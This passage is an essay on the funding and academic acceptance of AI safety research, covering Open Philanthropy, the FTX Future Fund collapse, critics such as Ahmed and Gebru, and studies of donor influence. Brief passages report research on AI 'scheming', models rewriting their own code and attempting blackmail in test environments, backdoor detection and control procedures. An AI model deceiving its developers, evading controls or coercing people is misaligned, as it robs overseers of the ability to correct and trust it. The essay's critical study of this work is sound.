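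Some of Open Philanthropy's money went to universities, where it could help the field gain the academic legitimacy that MIRI had not. Open Philanthropy supported the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, and funded fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning. Russell already had a secure post and an international reputation, and his students would earn their degrees in a leading computer science department. These grants were much closer to Wanner's policy of funding economists willing to be influenced by psychology than to the decision to keep MIRI going.

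Open Philanthropy's largest early commitment was to OpenAI, a company-like nonprofit laboratory founded in 2015 that mostly worked on making AI more capable. In March 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, more than four times what FLI's 37 winners combined had received. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance.

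In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said that the grant was mainly a way to gain influence. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, frontier laboratories would matter far more than groups that studied only the risks. It also expected a partnership with one of these laboratories to raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk and give researchers better careers, and few donors have been so open about using money to win acceptance for their field.

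The announcement also disclosed personal ties. Amodei and Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two best laboratories for its purposes, but it did not say which advisers.

A public agency would usually have excluded anyone with such connections from the decision. Open Philanthropy could reply that nearly all the people who understood the subject knew each other, and that it had published the ties, so readers could take them into account. Both points are fair, but they would not reassure an academic who already suspected that the field was a circle of friends.

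Open Philanthropy worried about dominating its grantees. It said that an organisation with one main donor may answer only to that donor, who must then either risk giving bad advice that nobody else can balance or leave the organisation accountable to no one. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other large sources, but said this was less true of its other AI grantees.

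| Open Philanthropy grant | Sum | Share of the recipient's money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLI's grants programme, 2015 | $1.19 million | About a sixth of the first round |
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 for one year | About a quarter of its budget |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over three years | Undisclosed, alongside other large sources |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | About half of its budget, as a target |
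| MIRI, 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | In addition to the 2017 grant |

After 2017 Open Philanthropy spent more on policy. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for this purpose. Five went to the Future of Humanity Institute. Others went to established institutions in Washington, including Georgetown University, which received a 2019 grant for its Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center advised governments on AI and other technologies.

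Open Philanthropy admitted that it often could not tell whether a policy would help. Strict regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the danger or might shift AI development to countries with lower standards. It therefore preferred to fund research, training and careers over campaigns for particular laws. It also acknowledged that relatively few AI policy specialists shared its focus on extreme outcomes, and said it would support useful work by people with no interest in such outcomes. This broadened the range of researchers it could fund, although its staff still decided which questions counted as useful.

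### Ahmed's four mechanisms

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed began studying the field with four colleagues from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy. They published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024. They argued that effective altruists, people worried about human extinction and AI researchers had merged into one community, with shared moral convictions and its own ways of producing knowledge. They described four ways in which it recruited people and spread its ideas:

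- Online forums and career advice brought in newcomers. The website 80,000 Hours, for example, listed jobs and ranked causes by their importance, tractability and neglect. Ahmed found that many people mainly wanted somewhere to discuss the subject without stigma.
- Forecasts of when AI would reach certain abilities gave the work its urgency. A student who expected human-level AI within a few years had a strong reason to change careers at once.
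- Researchers circulated papers quickly, often on the forums, and built on one another's work before anyone outside had reviewed it.
- Prize competitions offered money for solutions and attracted people who had no job in the field. In 2016 MIRI had hoped to spend $5 million on prizes if it could raise enough.

Ahmed was blunter in her criticism on Overthink, where she said the community had created its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations and passed their findings to journalists and politicians. To an outsider, these organisations could look like several independent sources even if they shared donors and assumptions. She also thought the goals of alignment research were too vague for anyone to point to measurable progress, and that its leaders never had to discuss what society would lose if they were wrong.

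Ahmed's complaint about vague goals is hard to answer for this period, because Open Philanthropy had spent months on MIRI's work without settling how valuable it was. The rest of her argument is less damaging than it sounds, because behavioural economists also had their own workshops, a summer camp and a devoted funder, and a community can spread a correct idea by the same means as a false one. She also found most of her interviewees earnest, and many did not call themselves effective altruists. The important difference is that Thaler and Kahneman had to get their papers past editors outside their group.

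AI safety researchers have defended their publishing habits mainly by citing speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that machine-learning researchers in general have usually read the big papers online before a conference begins. Reviewers in computer science are also overworked and often careless.

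These replies explain why a safety researcher might post a paper before submitting it to a conference, but not why so many never submitted one. A machine-learning professor's unreviewed paper still reached other professors, who could challenge it, whereas a post on LessWrong mostly reached people who already took the problem seriously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts much of the criticism. It cites Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers share their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can check their claims.

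### What the early money made possible

The donors' main defence was that nobody else would have paid for the work. FLI told applicants in 2015 that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation or the Pentagon's research agency, because FLI wanted long-term, speculative or unfashionable work. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in international funding. Open Philanthropy made a similar argument for supporting MIRI, which it thought traditional funders were less likely to support than most other groups it might fund.

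This was probably true of MIRI, but much less clearly true of the academics. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of FLI's grant winners would have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would have. FLI's statement also described what it intended to fund, not what public agencies had refused to fund, so a list of safety proposals that the National Science Foundation had rejected would be better evidence.

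The second defence was that early money produced people who were ready when the problem became urgent. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it gave much of its AI funding to build a field that could respond to many possible futures, rather than to advance one line of research. On this view, a donor could fund a disappointing paper and still succeed if its author later did useful work.

Christiano's career supports the argument. In 2015 he won one of FLI's grants to study AI systems that act as a human overseer would want, without asking the overseer about each decision. He then worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Steinhardt was at Stanford when FLI gave him $88,050 for a summer programme for students. He later became a professor at Berkeley, where Open Philanthropy promised about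 $2.6 million for his laboratory's computing.

Both were talented enough to have had good careers without a donor, and DeepMind and OpenAI were also hiring people who wanted to work on safety. The grants may have affected what such researchers worked on, and how early, more than whether they became researchers. But for several years young scientists interested in safety had few other options, and if the field had waited for public agencies, it would have had fewer experienced people when companies and governments began looking for them.

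By the start of the 2020s, universities had only partly accepted AI safety. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called it a "nascent research community" with no conference of its own, although the largest AI conferences regularly held workshops on it. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving on a large scale through his FTX Future Fund. This gave researchers another rich donor to approach, but he was also an effective altruist, so proposals that challenged the movement's assumptions were hardly more likely to be funded than before.

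## AI safety after the FTX collapse: wider acceptance and new doubts about independence, 2022–2026

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund lasted less than nine months. It opened in late February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Future Fund*. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its staff's *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022).

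AI accounted for 76 of these grants and about $20 million. One of the larger ones was $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students at Cornell University to work on alignment theory. Many of the others helped people enter the field. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety, and up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course for as many as 100 students.

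Most of the AI grants came through regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Beckstead and colleagues hoped this would cover their blind spots and bring in a wider range of viewpoints. But they had looked for regrantors who "share our values", and estimated that they would probably have made about 80% of the regrants, by value, themselves. The regrantors found people the staff had never heard of, but seldom disagreed with the staff about what was worth funding.

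### The collapse and the clawbacks

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had made Bankman-Fried rich, failed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably not be able to keep many of its promises. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried had tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire".

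Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative for grantees who had lost FTX money, but it paused most new grants in the same areas that day. Karnofsky (2022), in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, explained that it would now have many more applicants and could fund a smaller proportion of them. Its own resources had also shrunk over the year, partly because shares in Facebook's parent company had fallen. It would honour existing commitments and still consider urgent requests. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people who had lost FTX money to apply, but guaranteed them nothing and held them to the usual standard. The pause lasted until late January 2023, when Karnofsky announced its end in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

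For most of 2022, the field seemed to have two large donors, but this did not protect it as it should have. When one failed, the other immediately had to ration its money. Both fortunes came from technology, so a downturn was also likely to shrink them at the same time.

Some grantees who had already been paid then had to give the money back. To repay creditors, a bankrupt company's lawyers can try to recover payments it made before it failed. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, according to the court's examiner, whom Open Philanthropy's legal team quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations were probably not worth pursuing, but Open Philanthropy's team knew of many people and groups that had received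 less than $50,000 and still got letters demanding it back.

Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The estate also sought a subpoena for records of at least $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit (Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023)).

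FTX's collapse had no bearing on whether its grantees' research was good. Templeton's early support for intelligent design had raised doubts about the foundation's scientific judgement, whereas FTX's grantees were unlucky to depend on a criminal. But a young researcher choosing between AI safety and a better-established subject could reasonably count the risk of losing funding against the field. A university can usually keep paying a doctoral student when a grant disappears, but an independent researcher living on a six-month grant has no such protection.

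### Good Ventures changes its mind

In 2024 a much smaller withdrawal, which involved no wrongdoing, exposed the same dependence. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes". These made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. Good Ventures made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and said it did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

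Open Philanthropy's program officers could therefore think a project excellent and still be unable to fund it. They had been interested in research on whether digital minds could matter morally, for example, but Good Ventures declined to fund it until 2025. The closure of Templeton's philosophy department had worried philosophers for a similar reason. In both cases, someone above the foundation's staff changed the plan after specialists had spent years learning what the staff valued.

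Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, suspected that the real motive was reputation. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes its view that Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything with "unacceptable reputational costs" for Moskovitz, and that Good Ventures would no longer fund almost any "rationality community building". Lightcone was hardly neutral, since it had lost its funding. If it was right, the donor was worried about grantees damaging his reputation, which reverses the usual problem of donors damaging their grantees' reputations. Many machine-learning academics had also looked down on LessWrong, so the withdrawal may have made the rest of the field look more respectable to them.

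### Whose harms count as safety

While the field was adjusting to these losses, governments were becoming interested in it. Britain put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023. Government involvement gave the field's critics more reason to ask who had decided what "AI safety" meant.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that the prevailing technical agenda could not address critical questions about AI, even as governments were setting their research priorities. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar summarises in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying the risks of an AI system in the context of the larger social systems it belongs to.

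Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, went much further. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Torres and Gebru, 2024), she and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a cluster of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they believe share roots in eugenics. In a discussion Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that "the eugenics angle" had been her main interest. Torres pointed out that Bostrom's institute at Oxford had shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

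The shared offices are useful evidence about independence, because an outsider might have thought the two organisations were separate. Where the ideas came from is much weaker evidence about whether they are true. The visitors who discredited the Eugenics Record Office in 1935 showed that its records were no good, and a critic of AI safety would have to show something similar about its experiments.

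In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish between the definition of AI safety that researchers give when asked and the one they apply in practice. Researchers usually give a broad definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In an influential 2016 paper, for example, Amodei and others wrote of "unintended and harmful behavior", which could cover both a biased hiring program and a rogue superintelligence.

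Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, people in the field often use one of two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to disasters that future systems might cause. In a 2021 paper, for example, researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined their subject with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and reduce them. This definition can include bias and privacy, but it leaves out proposals to license large models and philosophical arguments about why an AI system might seek power.

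These boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad definition because it explains what the field's varied projects have in common and because they expect it to reduce harm. If bias and catastrophe belong to one subject, funders and governments have to compare projects on their merits, and policymakers should hear from researchers in both areas.

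The proposal is attractive, but it creates a practical problem for peer review. Someone who audits hiring software may be unable to judge whether a proof about power-seeking is correct, and the person who wrote the proof may know nothing about employment law. A field this broad would need several separate groups of referees, much like those that already exist under different names.

Their history also complicates the charge that donors narrowed the field. They find that defining AI safety in terms of catastrophe is as old as the phrase, and they quote MIRI, which held this view long before it had a rich patron. Donors such as Open Philanthropy greatly expanded a small community that already worried about catastrophe, rather than narrowing a broad subject, while people who studied bias and surveillance had to look elsewhere for money.

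Donors sometimes tried to steer a mainstream topic towards their own concerns. Computer vision researchers had long studied adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. In 2022 the Future Fund gave $30,000 for best-paper prizes on the subject at a workshop of a leading vision conference. It expected the winning papers to be more relevant to "long-term threat models" than most work on adversarial robustness. The sum was small and the purpose was public, but graduate students would have noticed the prizes when deciding how to frame their papers.

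### How the field has answered

One reply is that extinction deserves its own name because it matters more than anything else AI could do. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called the "purposeful confusion of terms" absurd. He thought a threat to civilisation was obviously different from the question of whom an image generator depicts as a car mechanic. He is right that the problems are different, but giving extinction risk a separate name would not settle whether that name should be "safety", particularly when ministers use the same word to decide whom to invite.

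Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) argues that AI safety is short of money. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks AI safety has too much money, but Lazar and Nelson objected to the field's agenda, and more money for the same agenda would not satisfy them.

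Others have tried to reconcile the two camps. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Gebru and similar critics as natural allies and says they deserve as much support as possible, although Gebru had dismissed effective altruism in much ruder terms. Weidinger and colleagues, whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, thought in 2023 that generative AI was already "forcing a collapse" of the division between them.

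Developments in AI have since given this view some support. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the company's own "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. Such misuse of an existing product could be catastrophic, so the risk fits neither the old picture of distant superintelligence nor the usual list of social harms. People on both sides now use some of the same tests. But the critics' point about who gets heard still stands. Coefficient Giving reports that more than 4,500 people have taken courses from BlueDot Impact, one of its grantees, and that some of them now work at the United Nations, Britain's AI safety institute and the main AI companies. Researchers on bias and surveillance had no donor of comparable size funding training for those jobs.

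### Complaints from neighbouring fields

Other academics accept that AI can be dangerous but think the field's scholarship is poor. Many of their complaints concern mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Older methods might show which words in a sentence most affected a model's answer, whereas mechanistic researchers want to know what the model represents internally and what steps it takes to reach the answer. This appeals to safety researchers because a deceptive system might pass any test of its behaviour, but examining its internal workings might reveal the deception.

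Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, already had methods for studying language models. They complained that the newcomers did not "meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so kept reinventing existing techniques. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics had embraced the topic anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

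A donor can change what university departments work on without giving them a grant. Jobs and fellowships funded by the donor attract students to a field, and professors with no interest in the donor's priorities will still supervise them.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He has his own research agenda to promote, but his complaint is notable because he works in the field. Not every large funder stayed committed to interpretability. By late 2025, Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work on the subject.

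Reinventing a technique wastes time but doesn't make the results wrong. The greater harm may be to the field's standing in neighbouring fields. People who find their own work uncited in a newcomer's paper are unlikely to cite the newcomer, and departments will ask those same people for references.

In 2025, a team raised a criticism that is more serious, if it is right. They compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system would hide its real aims and work against its developers, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The early researchers reported that chimpanzees could use signs much as people use words, but sceptics later concluded that the animals were mostly imitating their trainers or responding to cues. The researchers had lived with the animals and hoped for a breakthrough, and they read too much into a few striking episodes.

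According to the passage Transformer quotes, a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers that reported rogue behaviour. They belonged to a close community that had long argued superintelligence might arrive soon. The team thought this made these researchers prone to "over-interpret" what they saw. It still considered scheming a serious risk, which was why it wanted stronger evidence.

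Coefficient Giving tells potential funders that models have surreptitiously rewritten their own code and tried to blackmail their designers in "artificial testing environments". These things happened, but it is hard to say what they mean, because a researcher built each environment and chose what to put in it. A model might be pursuing a goal of its own, or continuing a story the researcher had more or less written for it.

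The comparison with apes has limits. An ape experiment took years and depended on one animal, whereas anyone with access to the same model can rerun a scheming test in an afternoon with different wording. Sceptics and believers could also agree in advance on what would count as scheming, as the rival camps did in Templeton's consciousness experiments. Parapsychology's best results came from believers and disappeared when sceptics ran the sessions, so it would be useful to see whether sceptics get the same results when they run the scheming tests.

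The field's publishing habits made such outside checks rarer than necessary. Krueger had heard reasons for skipping peer-reviewed venues, and Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, added a more urgent one. He told Transformer that someone may think "We can't be standing around writing" if they expect human-level AI within two years.

Some of the field's own venues are also hard for strangers to enter. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough. By contrast, most large machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so a stranger's paper has at least some chance there. Hiring, like Forum membership, favors people who are already known. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had just recruited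 a team, told Transformer that someone he already knew was "just so much easier" to take on than an applicant he would have to vet.

### Students, posts and public money

While these arguments continued, AI safety became popular in universities. Saphra, who had compared the earlier attitude towards the field to suspicion of religious recruiters, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications in 2025 as in 2022 and had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

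The rise in applications to MATS is the clearest sign of acceptance, because young people are committing several years to the field. But MATS depends largely on donors linked to effective altruism, and its alumni often go to organisations with similar backers. MATS says that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Applicants may be counting on continued support from these donors as much as on acceptance by university departments. Interest in every kind of AI was also growing, so some of the increase would have happened without the donors.

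Universities have started to hire researchers in the field. Krueger is a professor in Montreal, and Boston University has offered a professorship to Saphra, who works on how models function. The offer to Saphra is particularly good evidence that the field's main funders no longer have sole control of the subject, because she argues with them and has been so critical of the safety community.

General journals and conferences have also become more open to AI safety. *Science* published Lazar and Nelson's criticism of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, philosophers at Stanford and Rutgers, wrote a long paper on how to define it, and they argue that AI safety is clearly a discipline in the sense of a recognisably cohesive community of researchers. In 2022 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted a competition to detect neural networks that would suddenly change their behaviour under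 certain conditions. The Future Fund had promised $50,000 for the prizes, which helped make the event attractive, but NeurIPS was under no obligation to accept the competition.

The most impressive evidence comes from governments that have adopted ideas donors once paid for. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, developed safety procedures intended to work even if an AI system tries to defeat them. Britain's AI Security Institute now does research of this kind. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, used Coefficient Giving's money to create Cybench, a set of tasks that measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators use it to test new models before release. Coefficient Giving itself cites these examples as successes, but a government has its own experts and does not need to adopt work to please a foundation.

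Political interest does not necessarily show academic acceptance. A minister can create an institute because the danger seems urgent, without any panel of professors ranking its work against chemistry or economics. Competitive public grants would be better evidence, but the field has made less progress in winning them. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, although the National Science Foundation has run one programme jointly with Open Philanthropy. By contrast, public agencies were offering molecular biologists more by the 1950s than the Rockefeller Foundation ever had, so the foundation could leave without doing much harm.

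### Who pays in late 2026

Coefficient Giving is still the field's best-known private funder. According to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, it committed more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. That is roughly $110 million a year. Coefficient's comparison with climate philanthropy, which totaled $9 billion to $15 billion, implies that AI safety and security received about a twentieth as much in 2024, or $450 million to $750 million. Taken at face value, these figures put Coefficient's share of that funding at between a seventh and a quarter.

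That looks low for an organisation that says it and Good Ventures account for a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. The two figures probably cover different kinds of work, and grants can take months to appear in public records. The calculation also leaves out Coefficient Giving's influence on other donors. It advises more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety and security, and will recommend a set of grants to anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. The field can therefore gain donors and still depend on the judgement of one group of program officers.

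Coefficient Giving acknowledges part of this problem, saying that other funders can correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to see that technical safety work had become more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate pool of money, was already paying for some of that work. Political groups have another reason to want more donors. A conservative organisation is more persuasive if conservatives fund it, and Good Ventures was sometimes unwilling to support such groups.

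| Source of money | Known amounts | Who chooses the work | What the payer has at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, mainly for Good Ventures | More than $205 million from January 2024 to late 2025 | Its program officers, within limits that Good Ventures sets | Its view of which risks matter most |
| Governments | £100 million for Britain's taskforce in 2023 | Ministers and their officials | National security and economic growth |
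| AI companies | In-house research, and part of a shared fund of over $10 million | Managers | Sales, share prices and regulation |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | The co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity | Each donor, often with an adviser | The value of any shares they still own |

Companies do most of their safety research themselves, but some of their money reaches universities. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals. Its grantees include the University of Toronto and the University of Illinois. This funding is very small compared with the companies' own budgets. In 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department could afford. An average doctoral student earned about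 a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

The largest new source of AI safety funding may be people who became rich by working at Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Many of its early employees came from the same circles as the field's first donors. Even at the company's February valuation of $380 billion, 0.1% of it would pay for more than three years of Coefficient Giving's AI grants at their recent pace. Nobody knows yet how much of this wealth will go to AI safety, since its owners also care about global health, animal welfare and other causes.

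### When the funder builds the product

A foundation that dominates a field can distort it by choosing which questions get studied. Templeton preferred questions about purpose, and Open Philanthropy preferred questions about catastrophe. Unlike these two funders, an AI company sells products that an unfavorable research finding could force off the market. If its researchers find that a model is dangerous, the company may have to delay the release or face new regulation.

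An AI company also controls whether its researchers' results are published. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. They commented mostly on how the work would look. Researchers learned to expect this and avoided projects that might not get clearance. Another former OpenAI researcher said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. Both spoke anonymously and about only one company, and Hilton, who worked there between 2018 and 2023, remembers feeling well insulated from commercial pressure for much of that time. Transformer dates the tightening of publication controls at OpenAI, DeepMind and similar companies to about 2022, when they began to turn their research into products.

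Outside researchers can avoid oversight by the company's lawyers, but they still need its models. Krueger says many people feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems, though some employees report having little more access than academics do. A safety researcher who falls out with an AI company may lose access to the models she studies, whereas a philosopher who loses a Templeton grant over a disagreement can keep writing.

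Readers cannot correct for the company's interest simply by assuming that the company plays down the danger. Tobacco companies denied that cigarettes were harmful, so anyone who knew this could discount what they said. AI companies often warn that their products could be catastrophic, then argue that this is why careful people like themselves should build them first. A company laboratory might therefore publish a frightening result despite the risk to its business, or because the result is good publicity. A reassuring result is no easier to interpret.

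Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff fall between foundation and company money. Each donor gives privately, so no communications department reviews what the grantees publish. But some donors may hold shares that could lose value if a group they fund won strict limits on Anthropic. Donors who sell their shares before giving have less of a conflict, though they may keep the beliefs and friendships they formed at the company. The worry about independence will prove exaggerated if groups that want binding limits on the leading developers raise money from these donors as easily as groups that test models for the developers.

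## What funding studies measure: topics, review, careers and trust

The history of a single field can show that a donor had opportunities to influence researchers, but it seldom shows how much difference the money made. Economists and medical researchers have tried to measure the effect of funding. Most have studied company sponsorship or grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and there is much less evidence about private foundations.

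### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also runs targeted competitions, each offering roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Foundations do much the same when they call for proposals. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, the economist Kyle Myers (2019) used 453 of these competitions, held between 2006 and 2009, to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He measured how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the aims of a competition, then looked at who applied. If scientists pass up money for a topic slightly outside their own, it must take a larger sum to get them to switch.

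Getting scientists to change direction turned out to be very costly. A scientist would need to expect about $4 million before changing their work by 30%. Changes of that size are common, but none of the NIH's usual grants pays so much. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a "qualitatively small difference" in direction required four times the usual funds, an extra $1 million a year. The amount on offer affected who applied, but how closely a scientist's past work matched the topic mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

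These results suggest that a donor mostly attracts people who were already close to its interests. At the price Myers estimates, the $8.3 million that Russell Sage spent on behavioural economics over 25 years would have shifted the research direction of about two scientists by 30%. Economists are probably cheaper to move because they don't have laboratories to re-equip, but Wanner more likely found people who were already changing direction. Myers's estimate also fits Coyne's complaint that Templeton picks congenial scholars better than the cruder charge that it pays people to change their minds.

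However, the scientists Myers studied could also apply for the NIH's ordinary grants, so they could ignore a competition that didn't suit them. If one donor supplies most of a field's money, the alternative may be no grant at all, and a much smaller sum might be enough to change what scientists study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also found that the extra cost of targeted grants might be more than offset because the scientists who pursued them were more productive.

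A foundation with a specific goal can still change a field's agenda. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, and their foundation strongly emphasized a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease (KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*). Vaccinated people could still catch malaria, but they would not pass it on. Such a vaccine makes more sense for a funder who wants to eliminate the disease everywhere than for one who mainly wants to protect the person vaccinated. The choice between these aims depends on what the funder values, and neither is unscientific.

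### Topics that suit a sponsor

There is more evidence on companies. Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, and her colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsors affect the choice of research questions. Most compared the topics of company-funded research with those of other research, while the rest examined internal company documents or asked researchers about their experiences. Bero explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that the companies' agendas rarely matched public health needs. The gambling industry, for example, tends to fund research on the psychology and genetics of addicts, and Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund studies of exercise than of sugar. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that in one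 sample of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% concerned a lack of physical activity and only 10% concerned highly processed food.

Peer review does not necessarily correct this. Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which supported both peer-reviewed and unreviewed projects. The reviewed projects dealt with matters such as fumes from carpets and whether an office plant improves the air, and none focused on secondhand smoke. The center's studies of secondhand smoke skipped peer review and never appeared in scientific journals, but they turned up in court cases. Referees may have judged every carpet study fairly, but they had no say in which topics the center chose to study.

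The effects of academics' ties to companies on university research as a whole are less certain. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found a bias towards companies' needs and others that found no significant change. It also notes that most of this work relies on case studies or on asking the people involved, who may not notice outside influences on their own agendas. The Templeton grantees who said they had felt no pressure may also have missed such influences.

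### The malaria memo

Late in 2007, Arata Kochi, head of the malaria programme at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the Gates Foundation in a memo to his director general. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'" because each one's funding was linked to that of the others. Each therefore had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", he wrote, and independent reviews of research proposals were becoming harder to get. He called the foundation's decision-making a closed process, accountable only to itself. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported on it in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008).

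Kochi's main example was giving babies an old malaria drug, Fansidar, at their two-, three- and nine-month vaccinations. Early studies had found about 25% fewer malaria cases. But each dose protected for only a month, the drug could cause rare and deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. WHO scientists had doubts about recommending the treatment, and Kochi said Gates-backed researchers and the foundation itself had met those doubts with "intense and aggressive opposition".

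Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that it did not second-guess its scientists or hold them captive, and that it encouraged "a lot of external review". A WHO spokeswoman said the memo expressed the view of one department. Kochi was combative. He had won admiration for reorganising the fight against tuberculosis, then lost that job partly because he offended donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation. That history could be a reason to distrust his judgement of donors, or it could explain why a more cautious official would have kept quiet.

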